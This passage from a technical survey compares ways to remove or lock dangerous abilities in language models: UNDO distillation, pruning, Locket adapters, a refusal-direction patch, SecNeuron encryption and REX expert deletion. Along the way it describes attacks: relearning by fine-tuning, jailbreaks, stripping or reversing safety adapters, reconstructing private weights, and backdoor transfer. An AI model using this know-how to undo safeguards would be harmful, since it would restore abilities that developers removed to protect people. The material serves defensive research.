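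Real unlearning methods have no oracle to copy, so they are unlikely to match its outputs this closely. If a near-perfect match still leaves the ability easy to recover, good behaviour after unlearning is very weak evidence that the ability is gone. However, in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic setting, even the oracle reached about 50 percent accuracy on multiplication and division under the strongest attack, so an attacker can teach a small, self-contained skill to a model that never had it.

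### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer that already had an oracle could simply deploy it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with the reference model after ordinary unlearning, and called the combination Unlearn-and-Distill. They tried three unlearning methods, each of which adds a term for the forget set to a term for the retain set:

- GradDiff, the gradient difference method from the pruning experiments, minimises −L(forget) + L(retain). L is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p for each token that actually comes next.
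- MaxEnt (maximising entropy) minimises KL(uniform, model) on the forget set plus L(retain). On forbidden text, it pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability.
- RMU minimises ‖h − r‖² on the forget set plus ‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set. Here h is the model's internal vector at certain layers, r is a random target vector and h₀ is the original model's vector for the same text.

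MaxEnt did well on language, raising the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.45, so the MaxEnt model's predictions contained almost no information about Korean. GradDiff pushed the Korean loss above 30, so its model gave real Korean text a far lower probability than even guessing would.

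RMU did worse. Even its gentlest setting raised the English loss to 5.46, and the Korean loss reached only 7.27. Its results on Llama 3, however, were strong. Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest that RMU may look better on WMDP because the text usually used for unlearning there doesn't isolate the dangerous material well.

In the distillation step, the student had the same architecture as the teacher but started with random weights. It trained on the same text as the reference model, including the Korean or the multiplication problems, for the same number of steps. A MaxEnt teacher's predictions on Korean are nearly uniform, so the student can learn very little from them.

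With all three unlearning methods and in both settings, the distilled models relearned much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some came close to the oracle. Distillation can pass on any unwanted ability that remains in the teacher's outputs, and the weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was poor. That teacher had 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for MaxEnt.

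Distillation also failed in an experiment that Lee and colleagues mention in a footnote. They trained a small teacher to unlearn telling stories involving trees, then distilled it into a small student, which was still vulnerable to relearning. Trees may be hard to separate from everything else in a children's story, and the teacher's other predictions may have passed on information about them. The same could happen with offensive hacking, which is harder to separate from related knowledge than Korean is from English.

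### Is this better than filtering the training data?

A developer could instead remove the forbidden material and retrain from scratch, but this requires classifying all of the training data. The unlearning step in Unlearn-and-Distill used labels for less than 0.01 percent of it. Filtering is also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents. Only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8 percent of the training data.

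A commenter on Lee and colleagues' post doubted that Unlearn-and-Distill avoids this problem. A developer could train a classifier on the same small set of labels and use it to label the rest of the data. A model trained with RMU may in effect contain such a classifier, since it seems to produce noise when it detects harmful text and to behave normally otherwise. If so, a student trained on its outputs would inherit the classifier's mistakes.

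The researchers replied that developers can't always predict which data will produce a harmful ability. With unlearning, a developer can start from harmful outputs it has already seen and refine the suppression before distilling. They also expected small differences in the teacher's predictions on harmless text to matter, as with the word "Turin" in the example above, but had not tested this. The first argument seems stronger, especially for a developer that has discovered misuse of a finished model. The developer would still need a way to check that the suppression works on forbidden text beyond its small labelled sample.

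### UNDO damages the old weights instead of discarding them

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training the original. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The damage follows the formula

perturbed weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · noise

The suppressed weights are the model's weights after unlearning, and the noise is made of random numbers like those used to initialise a new model. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.05 and a noise value of −0.04 give 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.04) = 0.0176. Almost all of the change in this example comes from shrinking the old weight.

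Setting α to zero leaves the unlearned model as it was. Setting both α and β to 1 replaces it with a randomly initialised model, which turns UNDO into Unlearn-and-Distill. Between these values, a higher α makes the student more resistant to relearning but also damages it more, so distillation needs more computation to restore its useful abilities. The value of β made much less difference.

The researchers distilled until the student reached 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the retain set or had made one pass through the pre-training data. Higher values of α gave more robust models in both settings. In the language setting, α = 0.2 already slowed relearning noticeably, but the arithmetic setting required at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement.

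Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation and labels for only 0.01 percent of the data. Weaker settings need less computation, but the savings are modest. A critic calculated that closing half the robustness gap between ordinary unlearning and filtered retraining took about 30 percent of the computation needed to train from scratch, and called this "brutally expensive". Lee and colleagues replied that their attack was very strong and that developers previously had no such intermediate option.

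These percentages could be much higher or lower for a large model. Lee and colleagues calculate computation from the number of training steps, but every distillation step also requires running the teacher, so the true saving may be smaller. The saving could also be larger, because distillation was unusually slow in their experiments. They suggest that they may have trained the original models too briefly, which would understate the computation needed for retraining, and that better settings might speed up distillation.

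UNDO also adds to the damage done by unlearning. In the arithmetic setting, MaxEnt lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5 to 79.5 percent. A student that stops training at 95 percent of that level could reach only about 75.5 percent. Longer training might recover some of the difference, but it would reduce the computation saved.

### Dangerous knowledge in Gemma 2

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Google's Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion weights, and measured its dangerous knowledge with WMDP. They first had to replace the usual forget and retain texts, which differed in many ways besides how dangerous they were. An unlearning method could reach a low loss by learning to tell the two collections apart and leave the knowledge that WMDP tests intact. They used another language model to rewrite both collections as questions and answers in the same format,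 which worked better. A developer assembling a forget set quickly during an incident could easily run into the same problem.

In this experiment, UNDO used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and adds no noise. Distillation then slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, whether the teacher had unlearned them with MaxEnt or RMU. But MMLU scores were 4.88 percent lower on average, and UNDO lost the clear advantage it had in the small models, because other methods achieved a similar balance between general ability and resistance to relearning.

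Stronger settings failed badly. The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent after distillation.

| α | MMLU |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

Gemma 2 did no better than guessing at α = 0.6, the value used to compare UNDO with other methods in the small models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short training, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the 2 trillion Google had used. At the same α, the small models had needed about 35 percent of their original data for language and 20 percent for arithmetic. If those percentages also applied to Gemma 2, it would need between 400 and 700 billion tokens.

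This explanation is plausible but untested, though a company would have more computing power and access to the original data. The small-model results show that replacing or heavily damaging the weights can remove an ability. The Gemma 2 results show only that a scaled-down version of UNDO helps somewhat. Neither set of results gives a reliable estimate of the resources needed to fully remove an ability from a current large model.

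### What can still reach the student

In a later essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of the researchers concluded from the project that no method that uses little compute is likely to remove one ability in a way that withstands a determined attacker, because training produces weights that each support many abilities. In this view, heavy damage to the weights is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. Distillation is attractive because companies already use it to make cheaper models.

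*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) disputes the need to damage the model. Across 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack, it reports that the attack reversed only the unlearning done after retain performance had worsened by 0.1 percent. If this holds under attacks as strong as those used on UNDO, retraining a whole student may be unnecessary for removing some kinds of knowledge.

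UNDO also damages weights indiscriminately. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the distance a model's weights move is a poor guide to how well it resists relearning, because a random change can be as large as a targeted one. Resistance should depend on whether the changes are concentrated in the weights that support the forbidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues agree that more selective noise is promising. It might reduce the compute needed for distillation, but it would require finding the right weights, which has proved difficult for general skills.

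The essay also uses research on "subliminal learning" to explain why a fresh student works. In that research, a teacher passed on traits through apparently unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, but only to students that had started from the same weights as the teacher. By this argument, a randomly initialised student should be fairly safe from hidden traits, but UNDO's student should be less safe because it starts from what remains of the teacher's weights.

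Newer results make it less certain that distilling into a fresh student removes unwanted capabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes training a teacher on questions from GPQA, a difficult science exam. Every student then improved on GPQA, including those that saw only number sequences written by the teacher. The students came in several sizes, so they can't all have shared the teacher's starting weights.

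The experimenters also gave a teacher a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it refuse when a particular trigger appeared. The backdoor transferred only weakly when students learned from text the teacher had written, but substantially more when they learned from the teacher's probabilities, as they do in both Unlearn-and-Distill and UNDO. These teachers had not been through unlearning, so the result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, but it is a good reason to run a relearning test on every new student.

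Shilov and colleagues' method is for developers that know before pre-training what they may want to remove. It reserves some neurons and attention heads for the forbidden subject, lets labelled examples of that subject update only those parts during pre-training, and sets those parts to zero afterwards. On a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, this slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 percent. The method doesn't help with a model already in use.

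### Pruning followed by recovery training

If the only aim is a smaller model for a particular task, starting from scratch is rarely the best choice. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) compared distillation with pruning a large model and then training what remains to recover performance. They suggest that narrow models might be safer as well as cheaper, since a coding assistant doesn't need to know about dangerous biology.

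Their language experiment used Python code as the narrow task. They distilled by training new models of nine sizes to match the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. They pruned by removing neurons and parts of the internal vectors from a 1-billion-weight Llama model, then training it further on Python. The pruned models predicted Python better than distilled models of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Pruning also did better on a small image task, recognising even digits.

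Michaud and colleagues used gradients to estimate how important each part of the model was for Python, then removed the least important parts. This worked better than random pruning at first, but the difference disappeared with recovery training. In one run, the model pruned by importance took 5,365 steps to return to the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301 after the same number of steps. The researchers conclude that Python ability is not confined to a distinct set of neurons, or at least not to one they can find with their scores.

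This is useful for a developer that wants to save money, but it suggests that a pruned skill can return in other neurons, as the earlier experiment with place names did. Michaud and colleagues did not measure what their pruned language models could still do outside Python, so the experiment provides no evidence that pruning removed anything else.

The researchers tested this on an artificial task in which small networks learned two groups of logical puzzles. They pruned each network as far as they could while keeping one group recoverable, but further training could often restore some of the other group too. Results varied considerably between networks. When they trained with a penalty that drives whole neurons towards zero before pruning, they could no longer recover the unwanted group. The experiment does not show whether the penalty would work as well on abilities in a large language model.

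Pruning is more efficient in this comparison because the student keeps many of the teacher's weights, which makes pruning and recovery training quick. Keeping those weights also makes pruning a doubtful defence against tampering. In Lee and colleagues' oracle experiment, a student that kept the old weights quickly relearned the removed capability, even when its outputs had shown no sign of it.

The puzzle results also suggest a limit on distilling only the abilities a developer wants to keep. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on simple puzzles together with a harder one that combined them, and 27 learned the harder puzzle. None of the 40 networks trained on the harder puzzle alone learned it. If some real skills depend on simpler ones in this way, a student may need fairly broad training data to become good at a narrow job. The researchers call the task contrived and don't know how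 common such effects are in practice.

### Token budgets at production scale

NVIDIA's Minitron models give some idea of how much training companies use for distillation. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how NVIDIA took a model with 15 billion weights, which had trained on 8 trillion tokens, and pruned it to about 8 billion and 4 billion weights. Each smaller model then trained on about 94 billion tokens, with the original model as its teacher.

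Those 94 billion tokens are only about 1.2 percent of the original token budget, but over 300 times as much text as Lee and colleagues used for Gemma 2. This suggests that a well-funded developer could carry UNDO much further than they did. Still, 94 billion tokens might not be enough, because the Minitron students started with carefully chosen, working weights, and a randomly initialised student would presumably need far more. NVIDIA was also not trying to remove any ability.

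Lee and colleagues note that companies typically distil a model before post-training, partly because post-training a smaller model takes less compute. A developer that discovers misuse after release and goes back to distillation therefore has to repeat the post-training and safety tests on the new student. This makes distillation a poor first response to an incident, even for a developer with plenty of compute.

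The extra training is also hard to justify for a hosted model that users can only prompt. The unlearned teacher and its student should give similar answers, and Lee and colleagues tested only whether distillation slows relearning. Distillation may also protect against jailbreaks, because a prompt can't draw out an ability the model no longer has, but they did not measure this. The developer could deploy the unlearned teacher straight away and distil it later if it sells fine-tuning or plans to publish the weights. Rolling back a distilled model requires a full copy of the old one.

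Distillation makes the most sense before an open-weight release, particularly if the developer already plans to distil a smaller version. Unlearning then takes little extra compute, and the student can start from random weights. The developer must also keep the teacher private, because anyone who obtained it could restore the suppressed ability by fine-tuning.

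## Adapters that can be attached and removed: Locket

Unlike distillation, which discards the old weights, an adapter keeps them and adds a small correction that the developer can switch off. This makes it the easiest change to reverse, which is an advantage in a hosted model but a serious weakness in an open-weight one. Locket is the design most relevant to misuse. It lets a chatbot service vary what it refuses from customer to customer.

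### Low-rank adapters

Locket uses a kind of adapter that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W and an input x, the adapted layer computes

output = Wx + BAx

Training changes the matrices B and A and leaves W fixed. If W has d rows and k columns, then B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where r, the adapter's rank, is much smaller than d or k. Each row of A detects one pattern in the input, and the layer adds the matching column of B to its output when that pattern appears.

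A typical matrix in a model with 7 or 8 billion weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 weights each, so the adapter has 131,072 weights, about 0.8 percent as many as the matrix it modifies.

The product BA is a sum of 16 rank-one matrices like the one ROME adds, except that an adapter learns them from examples. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

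Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, with a rank-4 adapter. The adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy of the model. One base model and a hundred adapters would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Adapters therefore make it practical to keep a different version for each group of customers.

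### Separate and merged adapters

An operator who keeps the adapter separate can detach it by leaving out the term BAx. The operator can instead merge it by computing W′ = W + BA once and storing only the result. W′ has the same shape as W, so the merged model runs as fast as the original.

Anyone who still has B and A can undo the merge, because W′ − BA = W. As with weight edits, rounding can make the recovered weights inexact, so it is safer to keep a copy of W as well.

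Hu and colleagues point out that a merged model can't apply different adapters to different requests in the same pass. This is a drawback because services usually process several requests together. Keeping the adapters separate solves the problem but slows the model somewhat. A service that gives each customer different restrictions has to make this trade-off.

### How Locket locks a feature

*Locket* describes a provider that wants to sell abilities such as mathematics or coding as separate features, so the model has to refuse requests for features that a customer hasn't paid for. The paper suggests other uses, including locking dangerous abilities and withholding medical or legal advice until a regulator approves it, but its experiments cover only ordinary skills.

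When a customer logs in, an access-control module looks up which features that customer may use. It selects the adapters that lock all the other features, combines them and adds them to the frozen base model. A customer who may use every feature gets the base model with no adapter. The same arrangement could lock malware writing for everyone except verified security firms.

Each adapter is trained to make the model reply that the user is not authorised when a question needs the locked feature. During training, a KL term keeps the model's predictions on general conversations close to the original ones.

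Ordinary refusal training is often easy to get around with a jailbreak, so Locket uses latent adversarial training. For each question, the procedure first searches for a small disturbance δ to the model's internal vectors that makes a useful answer as likely as possible. It then trains the adapter, with the disturbance in place, to minimise

−log p(refusal | question, δ) − log(1 − p(useful answer | question, δ))

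The first term is low when the refusal is likely, and the second is low when the useful answer is unlikely. Jailbreaks also work by changing the model's internal vectors, so an adapter that withstands the worst disturbance the search finds should withstand many jailbreaks. Each adapter trains for 100 steps and has 120 to 130 million weights, less than 2 percent of the number in the base model.

### Applying several locks at once

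Locket trains one adapter for each feature, so it needs only ten adapters to lock any of the 1,023 combinations of ten features. To apply several locks at once, it adds the adapters' matrices.

Simply adding the adapters together makes the model refuse too often, because each one pushes it towards refusing. With several attached, the model answered "Sorry, sorry" to everything, including requests for unlocked features.

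Locket therefore limits the spectral norm of the combined matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input vector. For each layer, the limit is

limit = τ · (largest spectral norm of any single adapter)

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two adapters have norms of 2 and 3, and τ is 0.8. The limit is then 2.4. If their sum has a norm of 4.8, Locket halves every entry in it.

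The paper compared Locket's way of merging adapters with eight existing ones on DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight mathematics model. Seven of the existing methods made the model refuse nearly everything, and the eighth left much of the locked ability available. Locket's method kept the locks intact and matched the original model's scores on the unlocked feature.

However, the experiments used a separately tuned τ for each combination of locks, with values from 0.45 to 0.9. Some work therefore still grows with the number of combinations, although tuning one number is far less work than training another adapter. The tuning also used 100 examples from each test set, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

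### What the locks blocked and what they damaged

The main experiments used DeepSeek's mathematics and coding models and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The locked features were mathematics, SQL database queries, summarising, and the general knowledge that MMLU tests. The table gives Llama 3's scores in percent with one feature locked at a time. The SQL and summarising scores measure how many words the output shares with a reference answer.

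| Test | No lock | Maths locked | SQL locked | Summarising locked | MMLU locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 28 | 0 | 28 | 28 | 22 |
| SQL | 88 | 92 | 0 | 93 | 89 |
| Summarising | 32 | 34 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| MMLU | 67 | 64 | 71 | 68 | 0 |

All three models scored zero on locked features, including when several of the four features were locked together. *Locket* reports this as a 100 percent refusal rate.

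The paper also reports a loss of at most 7 percent on unlocked features, measured in percentage points. In the worst case, locking SQL and MMLU together lowered Llama 3's mathematics score from 28 to 21 percent, a drop of a quarter. MMLU includes mathematics questions, so the MMLU lock probably taught the model to refuse some mathematics.

Interference was worse between closely related subjects. In a further test on DeepSeek's mathematics model, the researchers added locks for law, history, psychology, politics and philosophy, all taken from MMLU. Locking every feature except philosophy lowered the philosophy score from 49 to 34 percent. The model also still answered 6 to 11 percent of the questions correctly in the other four subjects, so those locks were no longer fully effective. This suggests that locking malware writing could also impair ordinary programming.

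Locket's main competitor was password-locking, which fine-tunes the whole model to refuse unless the prompt contains a password. With mathematics locked in Llama 3, the password-locked model scored 1 percent on SQL and 6 percent on MMLU, compared with 92 and 64 percent for Locket. Password-locking did much less damage to DeepSeek's mathematics model.

Passwords also leak. Locket doesn't need them, which the paper describes as protection against shared credentials. But customers can still share their accounts, so the provider has to watch for account sharing instead.

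### Attacks on Locket

The researchers tried four kinds of jailbreak, using 1,000 questions for each feature. Besides GCG, they used many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which use language models to devise and refine prompts. Attackers could practise on a copy of the locked model but could not change its weights. No attack succeeded more than 5 percent of the time against Locket, while the best attack on password-locking reached a success rate of 97 percent.

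The results are strong, but the tests had some gaps. The many-shot attack on mathematics used at most eight examples, far fewer than the 256 in Orgad and colleagues' test of B-TAP. The tests counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal words such as "sorry" or "unable", so a model that apologised and then answered would have counted as refusing.

The attacks also targeted models with only one lock. *Locket* argues that these results give an upper bound on robustness, because a prompt that defeats one lock still tends to work when other locks are present. The limit on the combined matrix can shrink each adapter's contribution, so a lock might be weaker in combination than alone.

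Locket's main advantage for incident response is that an operator can quickly switch a finished lock on or off. Attaching an adapter took about one second on a single data-centre GPU, and detaching it took 0.02 seconds. The service only has to attach the locks once per session.

### A safety patch that needs no training

Companies often download a model that someone else has fine-tuned from a public one. The fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals, and the company may not have the data or money to repeat the safety training. To address this, Han and Takahashi (2026) designed *Safety Direction Adapter*, a small patch that they calculate once from the original chat model and can apply to any model fine-tuned from it.

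They run the original model on harmful and harmless prompts and subtract the average internal vector for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. Scaling the difference to length one gives a direction v. The patch adds

ΔW = λ · v(vᵀW)

to matrices in the attention heads and MLPs. If a matrix originally produced the output y, it now produces y + λ(v · y)v. The part of the output that lies along v grows by a factor of 1 + λ, and the rest stays the same. With v = (1, 0) and λ = 0.2, for example, the output (3, 4) becomes (3.6, 4). In the version that Han and Takahashi favour, each layer has its own direction.

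Finding the directions for a model with 1 to 2 billion weights took one to two minutes on a single GPU. Each change is a rank-one matrix, so an operator can load and remove the patch like any other low-rank adapter.

Han and Takahashi measured four things on a scale from 0 to 100: resistance to harmful requests, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. The table shows the average change in points after patching, where a positive number is an improvement.

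| Original model | Fine-tuned versions | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

For the smallest models, the patch recovered about 55 percent of the average score lost in fine-tuning. It did worse on the larger models, which became safer but refused many more harmless requests. Three of the eight small Llama versions also scored lower overall after patching, which the averages don't show.

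The choice of harmless prompts explains some of this. The standard set included requests that sound dangerous but aren't. When Han and Takahashi replaced that set with ordinary instructions, the average change for one of the three failures went from −1.8 to +0.5 points, though they tried this on only two models. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are useful in a retain set, but they seem to work badly as one side of a subtraction.

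The patch was not clearly better than competing methods either. On the small Llama models, RESTA, an earlier method that adds a larger correction to the weights, had the same average gain. It improved resistance to harmful requests by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for the new patch, but made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

Small differences in these scores mean little because the three language models that judged the responses all agreed on only 22 percent of them. Using only one judge could turn an apparent gain in safety into a loss. The prompts used to find the directions also came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts.

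Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch resists attackers who adapt to it or who can change the weights. They also warn that someone could reverse the patch's sign to weaken refusals. They recommend testing each patched model before a high-risk release and consider an untested patch a stopgap.

### Removing an adapter from a hosted model

An operator who runs the model can add a lock after an incident, apply it to only some customers, and detach it if it blocks too much legitimate work. A company that serves an open-weight model from its own machines can do the same, because its users can only send prompts.

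Varying the locks by customer could avoid some of the harm that other methods do to legitimate uses. B-TAP made Llama refuse most harmless financial questions, no matter who asked. With an adapter, the operator could lift a similar restriction for a bank's fraud team and keep it for anonymous accounts. This works only if the operator can verify its customers, and anyone who steals an account gets its permissions.

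*Locket* notes that earlier researchers reactivated password-locked features by fine-tuning. It excludes this attack by assuming that users can only send prompts, so services that let users fine-tune the model need more care.

### Removing an adapter from downloaded weights

Someone who downloads a base model and a separate safety adapter can run the model without the adapter. Transformers, a widely used library for running models, makes this easy, and Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide describes how to load, switch and delete adapters in it. Some researchers try to avoid this weakness by protecting modules with keys or building them into the model's architecture.

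A developer could instead merge the adapter into the base model, using a function described in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, and publish a single set of weights. If the base model is already public, as Llama 3 is, merging prevents users from leaving the adapter off by mistake but adds no protection against deliberate misuse.

Merging helps if the base model has never been public, because a downloader who has only the merged weights W′ can't subtract the adapter's update BA without knowing what it is. But a refusal adapter only suppresses the ability, so fine-tuning may still bring it back.

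Publishing several merged versions of the same private model can also let an attacker reconstruct the original weights, as Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*. They needed 8 to 12 versions for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model and knew of no defence. A developer that gave customers downloadable models with different locks would create this risk. It is safer to vary the locks only on a hosted service and to publish at most one merged version.

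## Encrypted neurons and removable experts

Locket can vary its locks between customers only while the provider runs the model. Several newer designs are meant to do something similar for models that customers download, letting the developer restore an ability for chosen users while making it hard for everyone else to recover. This requires the developer to withhold something from everyone else, such as an encryption key or part of the model.

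### How SecNeuron locks a task

SecNeuron, a 2025 design by Wang and colleagues, encrypts a model's MLP neurons. Everyone downloads the same encrypted file, but each user gets keys only for the tasks the developer permits. A hospital, for example, might get keys for medical questions but not for writing code.

Like Pochinkov and Schoots, the researchers measure a neuron's importance for a task, I, by its average absolute activation. They then subtract a penalty instead of taking a ratio:

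score = I(this task) − λ · (highest I for any other task)

If λ were 0.5, a neuron with an importance of 0.8 for code and at most 0.2 for any other task would score 0.7. One with 1.0 for code and 0.9 for stories would score 0.55. SecNeuron picks neurons from the top of each task's list until their scores add up to a set share of the total.

Some neurons are on the lists for several tasks, and SecNeuron groups these separately. With two tasks, code and health, there is one group for code alone, one for health alone and one for both. Each group has its own key for AES, a standard cipher that encrypts and decrypts with the same key. A user with permission for either task can decrypt the shared group. This keeps the permitted task working, but it also gives the user some neurons that the forbidden task relies on. Neurons on no list form a final group that a user with any permission can decrypt,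 so someone with no permissions has no working model.

Another layer of encryption controls who gets the AES keys. It encrypts each key under a rule, such as "the institution is a hospital and holds a licence", and only a user whose attributes satisfy the rule can recover the key.

The user's software decrypts the neurons it can and prunes the rest. It detects a failed decryption by checking for values that look wrong. In a model that stores weights as 16-bit numbers, for instance, some of them are implausibly large. An unauthorised user therefore gets a pruned model, but the file still contains the missing weights in encrypted form. To restore a task in a model with 6.7 billion weights, the developer sends a new 694-byte key instead of another 6.4-gigabyte download.

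### How well the locks worked

Wang and colleagues summarise their results as accuracy below 25 percent on unauthorised tasks and a loss of no more than 2 percent on authorised ones. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. Their tests with five tasks gave less clear-cut results. The table shows accuracy in percent for the 27-billion-weight Gemma 2, with an asterisk marking each locked task.

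| Locked tasks | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 63 | 82 | 86 | 60 |
| Health | 28* | 63 | 81 | 87 | 61 |
| Health, maths | 27* | 61 | 78 | 47* | 59 |
| Health, code | 28* | 60 | 51* | 85 | 59 |
| Health, email, code | 22* | 29* | 37* | 83 | 56 |
| All | 0* | 0* | 0* | 0* | 0* |

Leaving aside the last row, only one of the eight locked scores is below 25 percent, and some authorised tasks lost about four points. The researchers used the same selection threshold for every task and expect better results from tuning it.

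Next-token accuracy probably overstates how much of a locked ability remains, since much of any program is easy to predict. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 for code that could serve as ransomware, the unlocked model wrote it, while the version with coding locked produced nothing meaningful. On a collection of malicious code, locking reduced accuracy from 59 to 15 percent.

That reduction came from locking all programming. Wang and colleagues see little practical value in finer divisions and would treat even Python and Java as a single task. SecNeuron therefore suits a hospital that needs no code, but not a software company that wants to block malware while keeping all other programming.

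### The comparison with other methods

Wang and colleagues also compare SecNeuron with five other approaches in a table. They fault fine-tuning and distillation for leaving other abilities in place, citing a Llama model fine-tuned for code and a small GPT-2 model distilled for stories, both of which could still do other tasks. This is a fair criticism of distillation as companies normally use it, but neither model had been through unlearning, so the result is not evidence against Unlearn-and-Distill.

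They accept that unlearning limits the ability itself, but criticize it as irreversible, since a customer whose permissions change has to download another version. Safety training restricts what a model will do more than what it can do, users can remove filters from their own machines, and watermarks only help to detect misuse afterwards.

The table's column for robustness covers only malicious prompts. A user with the weights can also fine-tune them, and no column covers that.

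### What the encryption proof covers

Wang and colleagues prove that if the underlying ciphers are secure, someone without the key can learn nothing about a neuron's weights from the encrypted file. They also prove that users can't pool their keys to derive a key that none of them has. They estimate that finding a key by trial and error would take 2¹²⁸ attempts.

The proofs don't cover retraining, however. A task counts as locked if removing certain neurons pushes its accuracy below a threshold, with no training afterwards. Removing about 15 percent of the neurons is enough, so a user authorised for another task may hold most of the model as ordinary, trainable weights. That user might be able to restore the locked task by retraining, since DistilBERT quickly relearned place names after losing half its neurons. Wang and colleagues report no such test of SecNeuron, so its resistance to relearning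 is unknown.

The proof also depends on using AES correctly. In the mode SecNeuron uses, AES turns a key and a running counter into a stream of random-looking bits, which it combines with the weights. Encrypting two neurons with the same part of the stream would leak information about both. The published algorithm starts the counter at the neuron's index, so neuron 11 would reuse almost all of neuron 10's stream if the two shared a key. The software may avoid this, but a developer should check before relying on it.

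Encryption can't limit what a user does after decryption either. Decrypted neurons are ordinary weights, which the user can share or keep after the permission expires. Users who together hold permission for every task can rebuild the whole model. Wang and colleagues leave this attack out of scope and suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields its contents from the rest of the machine.

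### Moving dangerous knowledge into new experts

SecNeuron locks neurons in place and leaves the knowledge stored in other neurons unchanged. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) present REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models that is meant to gather the dangerous knowledge in one place before removing it.

In these models, a layer has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of the single large MLP in an ordinary transformer. A router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores process it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models in the study, has 40 layers with 256 experts each. Each layer uses eight of them per token, plus one that always runs. Despite the name, experts do not divide neatly by subject, and dangerous knowledge is spread across many of them.

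REX works in four steps:

1. It counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In each layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference and adds the copies as new experts. It also shrinks the weights of the eight originals by 30 to 70 percent.
2. It trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text can change only the old ones. The new experts are switched off for general text, so the model has to manage without them.
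3. During this training, extra penalties push the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and other tokens elsewhere.
4. It deletes the new experts, then applies a light round of RMU to those that remain.

Shrinking the originals is a compromise. At full strength, they would compete with their copies for hazardous tokens, and setting them to zero would severely damage general ability.

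"Moving" knowledge is a loose description of this process. In four of the six experiments, the new experts did not change during training because the researchers set their learning rate to zero. The copies already contained useful knowledge, and training mainly taught the router to use them while the old experts forgot. For biology, the new experts' share of routing weight on hazardous text rose from 17–27 percent to 65–76 percent.

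Unlike REX, Shilov and colleagues' method confines a subject to reserved parts of the model during pre-training. Jin and colleagues tried the basic rule from that method on a finished model, letting hazardous text change only the new experts. This left more of the dangerous knowledge in the model than the full REX procedure did, because it did nothing about the knowledge already in the old experts.

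### What deleting the experts removed

The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions at several stages. Fine-tuning here means training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material taken out.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
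| The same, fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| The same, fine-tuned with the experts back, then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

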